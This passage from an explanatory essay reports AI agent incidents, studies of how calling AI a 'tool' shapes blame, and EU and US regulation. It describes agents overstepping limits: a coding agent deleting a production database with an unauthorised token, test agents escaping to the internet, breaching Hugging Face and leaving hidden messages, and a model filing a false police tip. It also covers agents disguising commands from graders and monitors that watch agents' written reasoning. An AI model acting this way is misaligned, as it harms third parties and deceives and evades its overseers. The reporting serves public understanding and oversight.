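The reasons for the deletion are less certain than the sequence of events. The agent wrote a "confession" listing the rules it had broken, but a model's explanation of its behaviour may not match the cause. *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"*, a copy of an item from The Verge, warns readers to be sceptical for this reason. It also reports that PocketOS eventually got its data back. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that Crane emphasised Railway's design more than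 the model's decision.

### The false police tip

In a July 2026 test, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5, which had live internet access, to think of example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and then perform them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's list of limits. Claude was never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions".

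Late on 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia that had a form for people with information. The page did not describe the killer, but the model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description," and named the street mentioned on the page.

The tip emailed to the police went to spam, and they did not investigate it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that neither the police nor Anthropic knew about it until 28 September, when the company found it in its test logs. Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 October, and the police called the delay unacceptable. Late that day, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report such incidents, according to Stanciuc's *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026).

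The design of the test suggests that the model sent the tip because it was following instructions. Anthropic had told it to invent a task for each page and carry it out, and the obvious task on a page with a tip form is to send a tip. The model could have done this without wanting to mislead the police. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that Claude models also filed visa forms during tests, which fits this explanation.

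### Three senses of "told"

According to Brinsa, US Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said in September 2026 that when AI companies had claimed a system slipped out of human control, audit trails later showed it had done what it was told. An audit trail records what a system did and on whose authority, so people can check this version of the obedience claim.

Whether an agent does what it is told depends on what "told" means. It could mean the task someone gave the agent, the limits they stated or the access they granted. Suppose a manager asks an employee for a report, forbids overtime and hands over a key to the building. The employee has been "told" something in all three senses, and could obey one while ignoring another.

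| Incident | Task given | Limits stated | Access granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Attacked a company that had nothing to do with the exercise | Broke them | Went far beyond it |
| PocketOS | Deleted live data during a routine job in staging | Broke them | Used a token that allowed the deletion, but that nobody had given it for this job |
| Police tip | Did what it was asked | Followed their wording, at least as Anthropic reads them | Stayed within it |

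The police tip is the incident that best supports Ferguson. The model was doing the kind of task it had been assigned, with the access it had been given, though someone could argue that a false statement in a murder case is destructive and so broke the rules. The incident is also a modern version of Wiener's bottle factory, since following the instructions led to something nobody wanted.

In the PocketOS case, Ferguson is right only if "told" refers to access. Brinsa takes roughly this view, arguing that the agent broke its written rules but never exceeded the access it had been handed. But "handed" overstates how deliberately the access was given. An employee who finds the key to the safe in a colleague's drawer can open the safe, but few employers would agree that they had told the employee to open it.

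The Hugging Face break-in does not fit the statement in any of the three senses. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack only a practice program, and only by one route, and the agents' reasoning shows that they understood these limits. The limits also contradict Mike Masnick's comment that the agents were doing what they were asked to do, which was to reach a goal by any means necessary. OpenAI itself wrote of "dangerous actions that no human directed".

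Brinsa claims more broadly that an agent's practical power comes from access that people and organisations supply. That was true at PocketOS. At OpenAI, people supplied the models, the computers and the software server, but the agents obtained the internet access and the control over Hugging Face's servers for themselves. Brinsa's claim fits the OpenAI case only if an organisation with a security flaw counts as supplying access to whoever finds it, which would also mean that a homeowner with a faulty window supplies access to a burglar.

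Journalists sometimes switch between these senses without noticing. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 created fake online identities and tried to persuade a software developer to accept malicious code. Semafor reported that the agents "were doing what was asked of them", because the institute was testing their ability to attack. It also quoted the institute's description of the activity as "unsanctioned", which refers to the limits of the task rather than the task itself.

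In four other incidents, Anthropic told Claude during hacking tests that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake had left it connected. A model acting on that false information could break into a real company's system while treating the break-in as allowed by its instructions. These incidents give Ferguson's argument some support, because people made the mistake about access.

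Ferguson may have had other incidents in mind. His further conclusion that companies should answer for their agents does not depend on whether the agents obeyed, since an employer can be liable for an employee who ignored instructions.

#### Whether audit trails can settle it

Companies need a record that the agent cannot alter. In about 7% of the transcripts it examined, METR found that agents had disguised their actions, so that the record showed one command while the computer ran another. The cases it found were small tests of the technique and easy to spot, but METR could not rule out that it had missed better-disguised ones. The agents were trying to fool a grader they imagined, and METR found little sign that they wanted to deceive people.

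Most of the record survived, and it shows the opposite of what Ferguson described. In the police case, the record was accurate, but no one read it for 72 days.

### What might have stopped the agents

The PocketOS deletion gives the control claim some support. A token limited to its original purpose would have prevented the deletion, a request for confirmation might have prevented it, and a separate recent backup would have made it a minor problem. Engineers used all of these precautions long before AI agents existed. The claim's weakness is that people don't always take the precautions they know about, and an agent that searches for ways round an obstacle will find where one is missing.

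OpenAI argues that it had the means to prevent the Hugging Face attack too but had not applied them to its tests. When it later ran the same kind of tests with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. It also says that the system it now uses to monitor agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI tried that system on an incident it had already studied closely, so the result may overstate how well the system would work on an unfamiliar one.

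In late May, before the attack, an OpenAI team noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the people who later had to respond did not understand how important this was. In early July the agents' activity made the software server fail. The security team fixed a known weakness and rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the messages, and OpenAI restarted its tests. By 8 July the agents had regained internet access and started a new message board. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had locked them out.

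Wiener had warned about this kind of delay in 1960. OpenAI could stop its tests, but for more than a week nobody knew that it needed to. In the meantime the agents also gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's research network. OpenAI stopped the tests once it understood what was happening.

Someone at PocketOS who was asked to approve deleting the live database would probably have refused. Human approval would have helped less at OpenAI, where tens of thousands of agents were running at once and the most important actions were ones they were not supposed to be able to take. A company can require approval for the actions it expects, but an agent that has escaped its restrictions can take other actions without asking.

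### How often agents do this

Three incidents cannot show how often agents break their limits, because the rate also depends on how many tasks agents carry out. Ten serious failures in a day would be one in a million if agents carried out ten million tasks, but one in 10,000 if they carried out 100,000. Companies seldom publish the total, so outsiders cannot calculate the rate.

These cases are also not a random sample, because an agent that breaks a rule without causing visible damage will usually go unnoticed. Crane wrote about PocketOS because his company had lost its data. Hugging Face detected an attack and made it public. The police tip came to light because Anthropic searched its logs. Otherwise the police would probably never have learned that a machine wrote it.

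Of the three incidents, only the one at PocketOS involved a customer using an agent for ordinary business. The other two happened during tests, one of them a test of a model that OpenAI did not plan to release, with weaker safeguards than customers get. OpenAI's hundredfold difference suggests that such tests exaggerate the risk in ordinary use. But a developer watches its tests and can search their logs, while the people affected by a customer's agent may have no way to find out what it did.

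Even counting the incidents is difficult. The UK AI Security Institute listed 19 actions that two models took against real people and organisations, but Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that they came from "a few connected behaviors", so they could reasonably count as 19 incidents or as three or four. The Hugging Face attack could likewise be counted as one incident or as 700.

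Public databases depend heavily on what newspapers cover. The AI Incident Database includes a copy of Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026), which says the agent "goes rogue". The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, says the agent misinterpreted a routine task. Brinsa blames the agent's access. Someone counting "rogue" agents would get a different total depending on which description they used.

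Developers can do better because they hold the logs. After its hacking tests went wrong, Anthropic ran an automatic scan for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. It found the four incidents it already knew about and no others of similar or greater severity. This is good evidence that such break-ins were rare in the transcripts searched, but it doesn't establish a general rate of misbehaviour, because the scan looked only for signs of internet access and the company was looking for serious cases.

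METR has asked AI companies to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major developers. Calculating an incident rate would also require the companies to publish how many tasks their agents attempted in total.

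## Surveys and experiments on how the word "tool" affects judgment

Many people in this debate assume that the label given to AI affects how people see it. The letter writer whom Armer quoted in the 1960s wanted a friendlier label than "intelligent machine", and Altman told reporters in 2023 to keep calling AI a tool because it is so tempting to see it as a person. Researchers have tested this assumption and found conflicting results.

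### What people compare AI to

*From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest survey of this kind, which asked Americans for the best metaphor for how AI works. The researchers recruited about 1,000 people a month for 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024, in samples that closely matched the US population. They collected 11,790 usable answers and sorted most of them into 20 groups.

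"Tool" was the largest group, but it made up only about 10% of the answers, roughly level with "brain" and just ahead of "search engine". More people than that think of AI as an instrument, since others compared it to a search engine, a computer or a library. These four groups together account for about 31% of the answers.

One participant in the "tool" group compared AI to a car engine because "the more you put into it the more you get out of it". This comparison leaves open whether people could lose control of AI.

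The share of tool metaphors showed no significant trend. People compared AI to teachers, friends and assistants more often, and to computers and search engines less often. To measure how human-like each metaphor was, the researchers used a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it", as in "He is a teacher" rather than "It is a teacher". By this measure, human-like metaphors became 34% more common. The metaphors also suggested more warmth but slightly less competence. The survey ended before agents that book travel or write software were widespread, so people may answer differently now.

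People whose metaphors for AI were warm or suggested competence tended to trust it more. Demographics, the date and how much people used AI explained 12% of the variation in trust, and adding the metaphors and their qualities raised this to 21%. But everyone gave their metaphor and their level of trust in the same sitting. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot show whether friendly metaphors make people trust AI or people who already trust it choose friendly metaphors.

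### Credit and blame within one story

An experiment can isolate the effect of wording by giving randomly chosen groups different descriptions of the same events. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) describes an early one, prompted by a portrait that sold at Christie's for $432,500 in 2018. The auction house said an algorithm had created the portrait. The art collective that selected, printed and sold the image kept all the money, although it had apparently adapted code that a 19-year-old programmer had put online.

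At least 320 people read about a similar artwork. Some read that a human artist had used the AI as a tool, and others read that the AI was an artist. Readers of the second version assigned more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who created the learning algorithm, and less to the human artist.

These differences were modest, at roughly 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. If one reader were picked at random from each group, the one who had read the "tool" version would hold the artist more responsible about six times in ten. The effect was somewhat larger when participants divided up a cash award or a fine.

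In this experiment, calling the AI an agent helped the person using it. The maker received more of both the blame and the credit, although critics often worry that calling AI an agent lets its makers avoid blame. If the result held for other products, AI companies would have a reason to prefer the word "tool".

In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about AI's makers, but on weaker evidence. They gave 122 students a story about "Dr. A.I.", a medical chatbot whose advice put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" a dangerous cure. The other presented it as an instrument that a company had created.

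On a scale from 1 to 100, the students' average rating of the company's responsibility was 72 with the agent wording and 69 with the instrument wording. For the AI, the averages were 50 and 49. Many students had chosen 0, 50 or 100, so Petersen and Almor considered the averages uninformative and used a statistical model that also accounted for students' experience with AI. In that model, the agent wording lowered ratings of the company's responsibility, and it raised ratings of the AI's responsibility among students with little experience. The researchers had predicted that experience would matter, but a larger study is needed to confirm an effect that does not appear in the averages of 122 students.

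### Opinions about AI in general

The strongest evidence against a framing effect comes from *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), which analysed responses from 815 Americans. Most participants read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommender systems, in human-like or plain wording. In the human-like wording, for example, recommender systems influenced what people bought, while in the plain wording, companies used the systems to influence what people bought. Participants answered questions both before and after reading, such as who is responsible when AI causes harm and whether people might lose control of it.

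The researchers calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit the hypothesis that wording has an effect and the hypothesis that it has none. Unlike an ordinary significance test, Bayes factors can provide evidence that there is no effect. When the researchers combined the data for the two technologies, the results favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes and were inconclusive on the other.

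Another 97 people read articles warning that AI could cause a catastrophe. They came away with a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing, so the experiment could detect changes in those opinions. But the warnings did not clearly change views about who is responsible or whether people might lose control. The finding that wording has no effect is therefore less convincing for those two topics, because nothing showed that the questions about them could detect a change.

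The experiments on art and medical advice asked people to judge the events they had just read about, while Hou and colleagues asked about AI in general and about new examples. Wording might affect how people judge one story without changing their wider opinions. That would explain much of the conflict between the results, but nobody has tested it directly. Hou and colleagues also note that small effects could build up over years of exposure.

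None of these three experiments measured support for regulation. Other experiments have, but they varied something other than the word for AI. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), participants chose between proposed regulations that differed in purpose, in who wrote them and in whether they were national or international. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) reports that people who learned about deceptive uses of AI in elections became more likely to support strict oversight, and even a complete halt to AI development. Without that information, 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats supported a ban. It is still unknown whether calling AI a tool reduces support for regulation.

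### Blame when the machine cannot be at fault

According to the responsibility claim, only people and companies are responsible for harm, but many people also blame machines. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which a person set a harmless goal and an AI used illegal means to reach it. Participants blamed the AI more than the person. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies in which people blamed whoever had broken a rule, human or machine. In the third study, blaming one also reduced the blame for the other. Blame may therefore depend more on what an AI does in a story than on whether the story calls it a tool.

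*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines where this blame goes when the law does not let people assign it to the machine. The researchers asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two cases each, such as one in which an AI system deleted business data. The mock jurors divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person using it and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some of the fault. The researchers then told all the jurors that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

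Three jurors gave identical first answers in a case about a leaked manuscript, but revised them differently.

| Answer | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, all three jurors | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer, juror A | 10% | 55% | 35% | Not allowed |
| Second answer, juror B | 12% | 47% | 41% | Not allowed |
| Second answer, juror C | 25% | 30% | 45% | Not allowed |

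Juror A gave the AI's entire share to the company. Juror B spread it among the other three in proportion to their existing shares. Juror C moved it to the victim and the user and also reduced the company's share. If a court reduced compensation in proportion to the victim's fault, a victim with a $100,000 loss would receive $15,000 less under juror C's second answer than under the first.

How often blame shifted to victims and users depends on what counts as a shift. Among judgements that had blamed the AI, the figure is 73% if the company should take on all of the AI's fault, and 27% if spreading that fault proportionally counts as neutral. The lower figure is better evidence that jurors changed their minds, because it doesn't assume that the company should take on all of the AI's fault. But every mock juror was told that AI cannot bear fault, so there was no comparison group to show how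 many would have changed their answers anyway. Real jurors also hear evidence and argue with one another before they decide.

The experiment suggests that the responsibility claim may not make companies liable, because jurors can accept that a machine is never at fault and then blame its user or its victim instead of the company.

It also conflicts with some of the research on art. In another study by Epstein and colleagues, people who saw the art system as more human-like gave it much more responsibility than others did. Nguyen and colleagues found almost no such link, perhaps because they asked how human-like people considered the AI they used every day rather than the system in the case.

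### The nearest employee

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish studied accidents involving automated systems and how the media covered them. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she used the title phrase for cases in which people blame someone who had little control over what an automated system did. The front of a car crumples to protect its passengers, but in a moral crumple zone a person takes the blame and the technology keeps its reputation. An everyday example is a traveller shouting at an airline clerk about a flight the clerk did not cancel.

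Some workers now have a similar job explaining AI decisions. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes interviews by Christine Lee, Bilge Mutlu and Min Kyung Lee with 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management. In some finance jobs, the AI approved or refused a loan, and the employee had to justify the result to the customer. One employee said the system "kind of leaves us in the dark". The researchers chose the 16 as contrasting cases, so the interviews don't show how common this arrangement is.

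Experts disagree less about the risk of blaming the machine. In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) asked an international panel to respond to the statement "Responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." Of the 29 who answered, 55% agreed, 17% strongly agreed, 10% were neutral and 17% disagreed. Simon Chesterman, who agreed, described the failure he feared as "The model recommended, the agent acted, the human shrugged." Tshilidzi Marwala of the United Nations University strongly disagreed, arguing that such governance does not necessarily fail.

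The panel's answers are forecasts by a small, selected group, and do not show that any particular form of governance has failed. The accompanying article advised companies to name a person accountable for every decision. SmarterArticles points out that this could create the problem Elish described, because a company can easily name an employee who had no power to inspect the system or stop it. The accompanying article also recommended extending responsibility to developers and the companies that deploy agents, which is harder to arrange than naming an employee.

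### Whether the label changes how people work

Most of this research measures what people say, but *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) also measured what managers did. In its survey of 1,261 managers in finance and human resources, 31% said their organisation's leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, much as Jensen Huang does, and 23% said AI agents appeared on their organisation's staff or workflow charts.

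In the experiment that followed, 813 managers had 20 minutes to find mistakes in up to five documents. The documents were identical, but the researchers attributed them to an AI tool, an AI employee called ALEX-3 or a human employee called Alex. Across all the managers, the label had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome, including how well they checked the documents.

Among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their charts, however, the label "AI employee" had several effects compared with "AI tool":

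- Their accuracy score, which combines how many errors they caught with how many of their corrections were right, fell from 0.44 to about 0.37, or by 16%.
- The share who asked for another review, when an unnecessary request would cost them money, rose from 50% to about 72%.
- They assigned about 9 percentage points less of the responsibility to themselves and 8 points more to the AI.

The label did not clearly change how much authority managers wanted to give AI. Its effects on checking are also less certain than they look, because they come from a minority of the participants. If that minority was as large as in the survey, only about 60 such managers saw each label. Members of the same team also wrote *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026). BCG's summary of that article reports that managers in a study of more than 1,200 found 18% fewer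 errors when the AI was called an employee, but it does not mention that the effects on checking come from a minority.

The descriptions also differed in more than the label. Managers in the "tool" group read that they had drafted the documents with AI they had only recently started using. Those in the "AI employee" group read that ALEX-3 had written the drafts and had been on their team for six months. Managers in the "tool" group may have checked the drafts more carefully because they read that the work was their own, or that they were new to the AI.

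## Regulating uses or regulating models

The idea that AI is a tool has had a traceable effect on what legislators choose to regulate. Supporters of regulating uses rather than models compare AI to ordinary software. If a fraudster keeps false accounts in a spreadsheet, the law punishes the fraud but places no obligations on the spreadsheet's maker, because honest bookkeepers need the same features. If AI is also a general-purpose tool, they argue, its maker can't know what each customer will do with it, so the law should apply to the customer or to particular applications, such as hiring.

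Punishing users puts no duties on makers before someone does harm. Regulating applications puts duties on makers in advance, but only on companies that build products for sensitive purposes. Neither approach regulates the maker of the general technology.

### Robots as multi-use tools

In September 2010 two British research councils gathered people from technology, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences to discuss robots. The group wrote five principles, meant to inform debate rather than serve as law, and put them online the following year. The roboticist Alan Winfield's short version, in *draft ethical principles of robotics*, begins "Robots are multi-use tools". The first principle adds that nobody should design robots solely or primarily to kill or harm people, except for national security. Under the other four, humans are the responsible agents, robots are products that designers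 should make safe and secure, users should be able to tell that robots are machines, and some person should be legally responsible for each robot.

The argument for regulating uses starts from the premise that robots are "multi-use", but the group didn't conclude from this that the law should leave makers alone. Most of its principles are instructions for designers. In *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, Joanna Bryson (2016) explains that the academics in the group had all seen how eagerly people identify with machines. They feared that companies and governments would exploit this by presenting robots as the responsible party. They called robots tools to keep the responsibility on people.

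In *Robots are not just tools* (2017), Tony Prescott objected that the principles assumed too easily that people know the limits of future robotics. He accepted that most robots at the time were little more than tools, but expected new kinds that would combine properties of tools with psychological capacities. Paula Boddington made a more practical objection in a commentary summarised by the University of Oxford. She pointed out that people judge safety relative to a task, and that it may be hard to say exactly what task a robot performs within a complex system. European legislators faced the same difficulty when they tried to regulate general-purpose AI.

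### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it became law in 2024. Like the British principles, it treats AI systems as products with human makers, but its drafters followed European product-safety law, which is older than the principles. The Act's main concept is "intended purpose", the use a provider intends for a system, as stated in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. European medical-device law defines a device's purpose in nearly the same words.

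Under the Act, the purpose of a system largely determines its duties. A few uses are illegal, such as inferring employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Others are "high-risk", including marking exams, judging whether people are creditworthy and selecting job applicants. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data, document how the system works and let people oversee it. Some other systems carry only a duty of disclosure, such as telling a chatbot's users that they are talking to a machine, and most uses carry almost no duties.

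A spam filter therefore faces few legal requirements. If its maker sells nearly the same program to sort job applications, it becomes a high-risk system.

The Act's preamble says that AI should "serve as a tool for people", which is a recommendation about how people should develop AI. But the Act's definition of an AI system allows for varying levels of autonomy, so the legislators didn't assume that every system already behaved like a tool.

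### Models with no single purpose

A company that sells access to a large language model has no single purpose to declare, because its customers may use the model to write poems, diagnose patients or reject job applicants. If legal duties depended only on the declared purpose, the developer could write "not for hiring" in its terms and have no duties. A customer who used the model for hiring would have duties but would know little about how it was trained.

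At first, member states were inclined to leave general-purpose systems outside the Act. A draft from November 2021 would have covered them only if someone gave them a purpose that the Act regulated. In a 2022 paper, which *Time* published the following year, OpenAI told European officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, though people could use its capabilities in high-risk ways. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made it harder to ignore the lack of rules for such systems, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted for duties on the developers of what it called foundation models.

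France, Germany and Italy resisted in a joint paper of November 2023. They argued that the Act regulates the application of AI, not the technology itself, and that the risks lie in the application. They wanted developers of foundation models to follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. This is the clearest documented case of governments arguing for regulating uses instead of models while drafting a safety law. France and Germany also had an economic motive, since each had a promising young company building foundation models.

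Those who wanted the EU's AI Act to regulate uses rather than models largely lost. The final Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

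The systemic risks listed in the preamble include help with weapons, models that copy themselves, and problems of control related to "alignment with human intent". The last two don't depend on a customer choosing a bad use. OpenAI and the three governments still got part of what they wanted, because the Act doesn't classify general-purpose models as high-risk in themselves, and developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice. The record doesn't show how much their arguments contributed to this.

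The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. A year later the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The hiring rules were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and member states agreed to move the start to December 2027. Europe therefore began regulating models before it regulated most of the high-risk uses it had designed the Act around.

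### One model under both sets of rules

Suppose a developer trains a general model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations. A software company uses it to build a product that ranks job applicants, and a retailer buys the product. Once all the rules apply, each of the three has different duties.

| Company | Role | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | Uses the product to choose whom to interview | Follow the instructions, have a competent person oversee the ranking, keep logs, tell applicants about the system |
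| Software company | Sells a high-risk system | Manage risks, examine data for bias, document the product, design it so that people can oversee it |
| Model developer | Sells access to a general model | Document the model and explain its abilities and limits to the software company; because of its size, also test for systemic risks, reduce them and report serious incidents |

This division makes sense as long as everyone uses the system as intended. The software company knows it is selling a hiring product, and the developer knows how it trained the model. But suppose a manager at the retailer skips the product and pastes 200 applications into a general chatbot that runs on the same model. Anyone who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk can take on its provider's duties. The retailer might then have to document and test a system whose workings it can't examine.

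If the model instead breaks into another company's computers while its developer is testing it, the hiring rules don't apply, because nobody was hiring. The rules on systemic risk concern this kind of ability, but the Act exempts most research and testing before a model goes on the market. OpenAI didn't plan to release the model behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A law that regulates models can therefore fail to cover a dangerous one if its duties begin only when the model goes on the market.

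### California's veto and what followed

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down. The developer could not have released the model if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a weapon the model helped to create, or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that broke the rules.

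Supporters, including the neural network pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, argued that developers should check models for catastrophic abilities before release. Only the developer can do this before anyone else has the model, and lawsuits afterwards cannot undo mass casualties.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor, opposed the bill because it regulated a technology instead of its applications. He compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that if motor makers were held responsible for every harmful use, they would stop making motors or make them too small to be useful.

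Ng's comparison of models to motors is fair in that the makers of both know little about their customers. But the bill covered only critical harms and required developers to take reasonable care, so they wouldn't have been responsible for every misuse. Developers can also train a model to refuse some requests, while a motor works the same way whether it's in a blender or a bomb. Ng's argument is stronger for models that anyone can download, because users can remove the refusals from their copies and the developer can't shut those copies down.

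Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it ignored whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it imposed strict standards on even the basic functions of large systems. This is the argument for regulating uses, though the message does not contain the word "tool". Another of his reasons does not fit that argument. He feared that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones, so a law about large models could give the public a false sense of security. He also wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

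A year later to the day, Newsom signed SB 53, by the same state senator. It too applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so Newsom had accepted a law aimed at large models, but it mostly requires disclosure. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and face penalties if they don't follow what they published. They must also report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. Even if the state considers a model too dangerous, it can't block the release.

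SB 53 lists a model "evading the control" of its developer or user as one way a catastrophe could happen, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption that only users cause harm. Unlike the EU's AI Act, it also requires large developers to assess the risks of using a model inside the company. The law's reporting rules are narrower, because loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury. The Hugging Face break-in wouldn't have qualified on that ground.

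### Self-policing in Washington

The federal government has no equivalent of either law. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) writes that President Donald Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI in January 2025 and told federal agencies that December to challenge state regulation. In June 2026 he signed an order that lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, but only if developers agree, according to Newsday (2026). NOTUS reports that the White House had withdrawn a similar plan in May after David Sacks, the president's former "AI czar", raised concerns about its effect on the industry.

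The pressure grew in September, when Dario Amodei called on companies to slow the improvement of their models. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, responded on television that the companies had a responsibility to make AI safe, and opposed a moratorium (Saunders, *AIPolitics 29*, 2026). Sacks likewise said developers must ensure their technology is safe, and called the fears "a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

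On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of checks they promised:

1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking systems in unintended ways.
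2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

These promises are about how companies make and supervise models, and hardly mention what customers do with them. So an administration that opposed regulating models had accepted that developers need to control them from training onwards, but it disagreed with Amodei about whether the law should compel them to. The accord creates no legal duties, though it mentions that laws or regulations may eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

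Trump also signed an order that day telling federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". It gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). The new name makes AI sound much less like an ordinary tool, but the order put no new safety duties on developers, so it doesn't support the idea that a grander name will lead to stricter rules.

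None of these officials needed the tool argument. Johnson and Sacks said that responsibility belongs to the companies, which resembles the responsibility claim but places responsibility on the makers of models instead of users. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president said he preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. Someone could share that preference and still believe that AI is far more than a tool.

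### Amodei's proposals and Sacks's objection

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and powers to pace the most advanced development. Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on choices developers make. A model's safeguards partly determine whether someone can use it to build a biological weapon. Whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether the developer is willing to hold it back.

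*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes a proposed speed limit that would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. It also reports that Amodei suggested letting the government block training or releases, though he still opposes a general pause. The speed limit is hard to classify as regulating either uses or models, because it restricts one use of a model by its own developer.

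Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from competitors. He argued that audits and evaluations are fixed costs that large developers can absorb but that would not work for the many small custom models businesses build. To illustrate with invented figures, compliance that cost $20 million a year would take 0.2% of revenue from a developer that earns $10 billion, but 40% from a startup that earns $50 million.

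Whether startups would face that cost depends on which models the law covers. In October Sacks had attacked a bill, drafted by Anthropic and circulating in Congress, that set the threshold at 10²⁵ operations. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his estimate that leading models now take about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the bill's threshold.

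That is a good argument against that particular threshold, but it doesn't show that the law should leave models unregulated. Legislators could raise the threshold or exempt companies with low revenue, as California did for its main duties. Raising it would worsen the problem Newsom identified, however, because more small but dangerous models would escape regulation. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates have long worried about small models that people can download and alter. Legislators use the amount of computing because it is easy to measure before training, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

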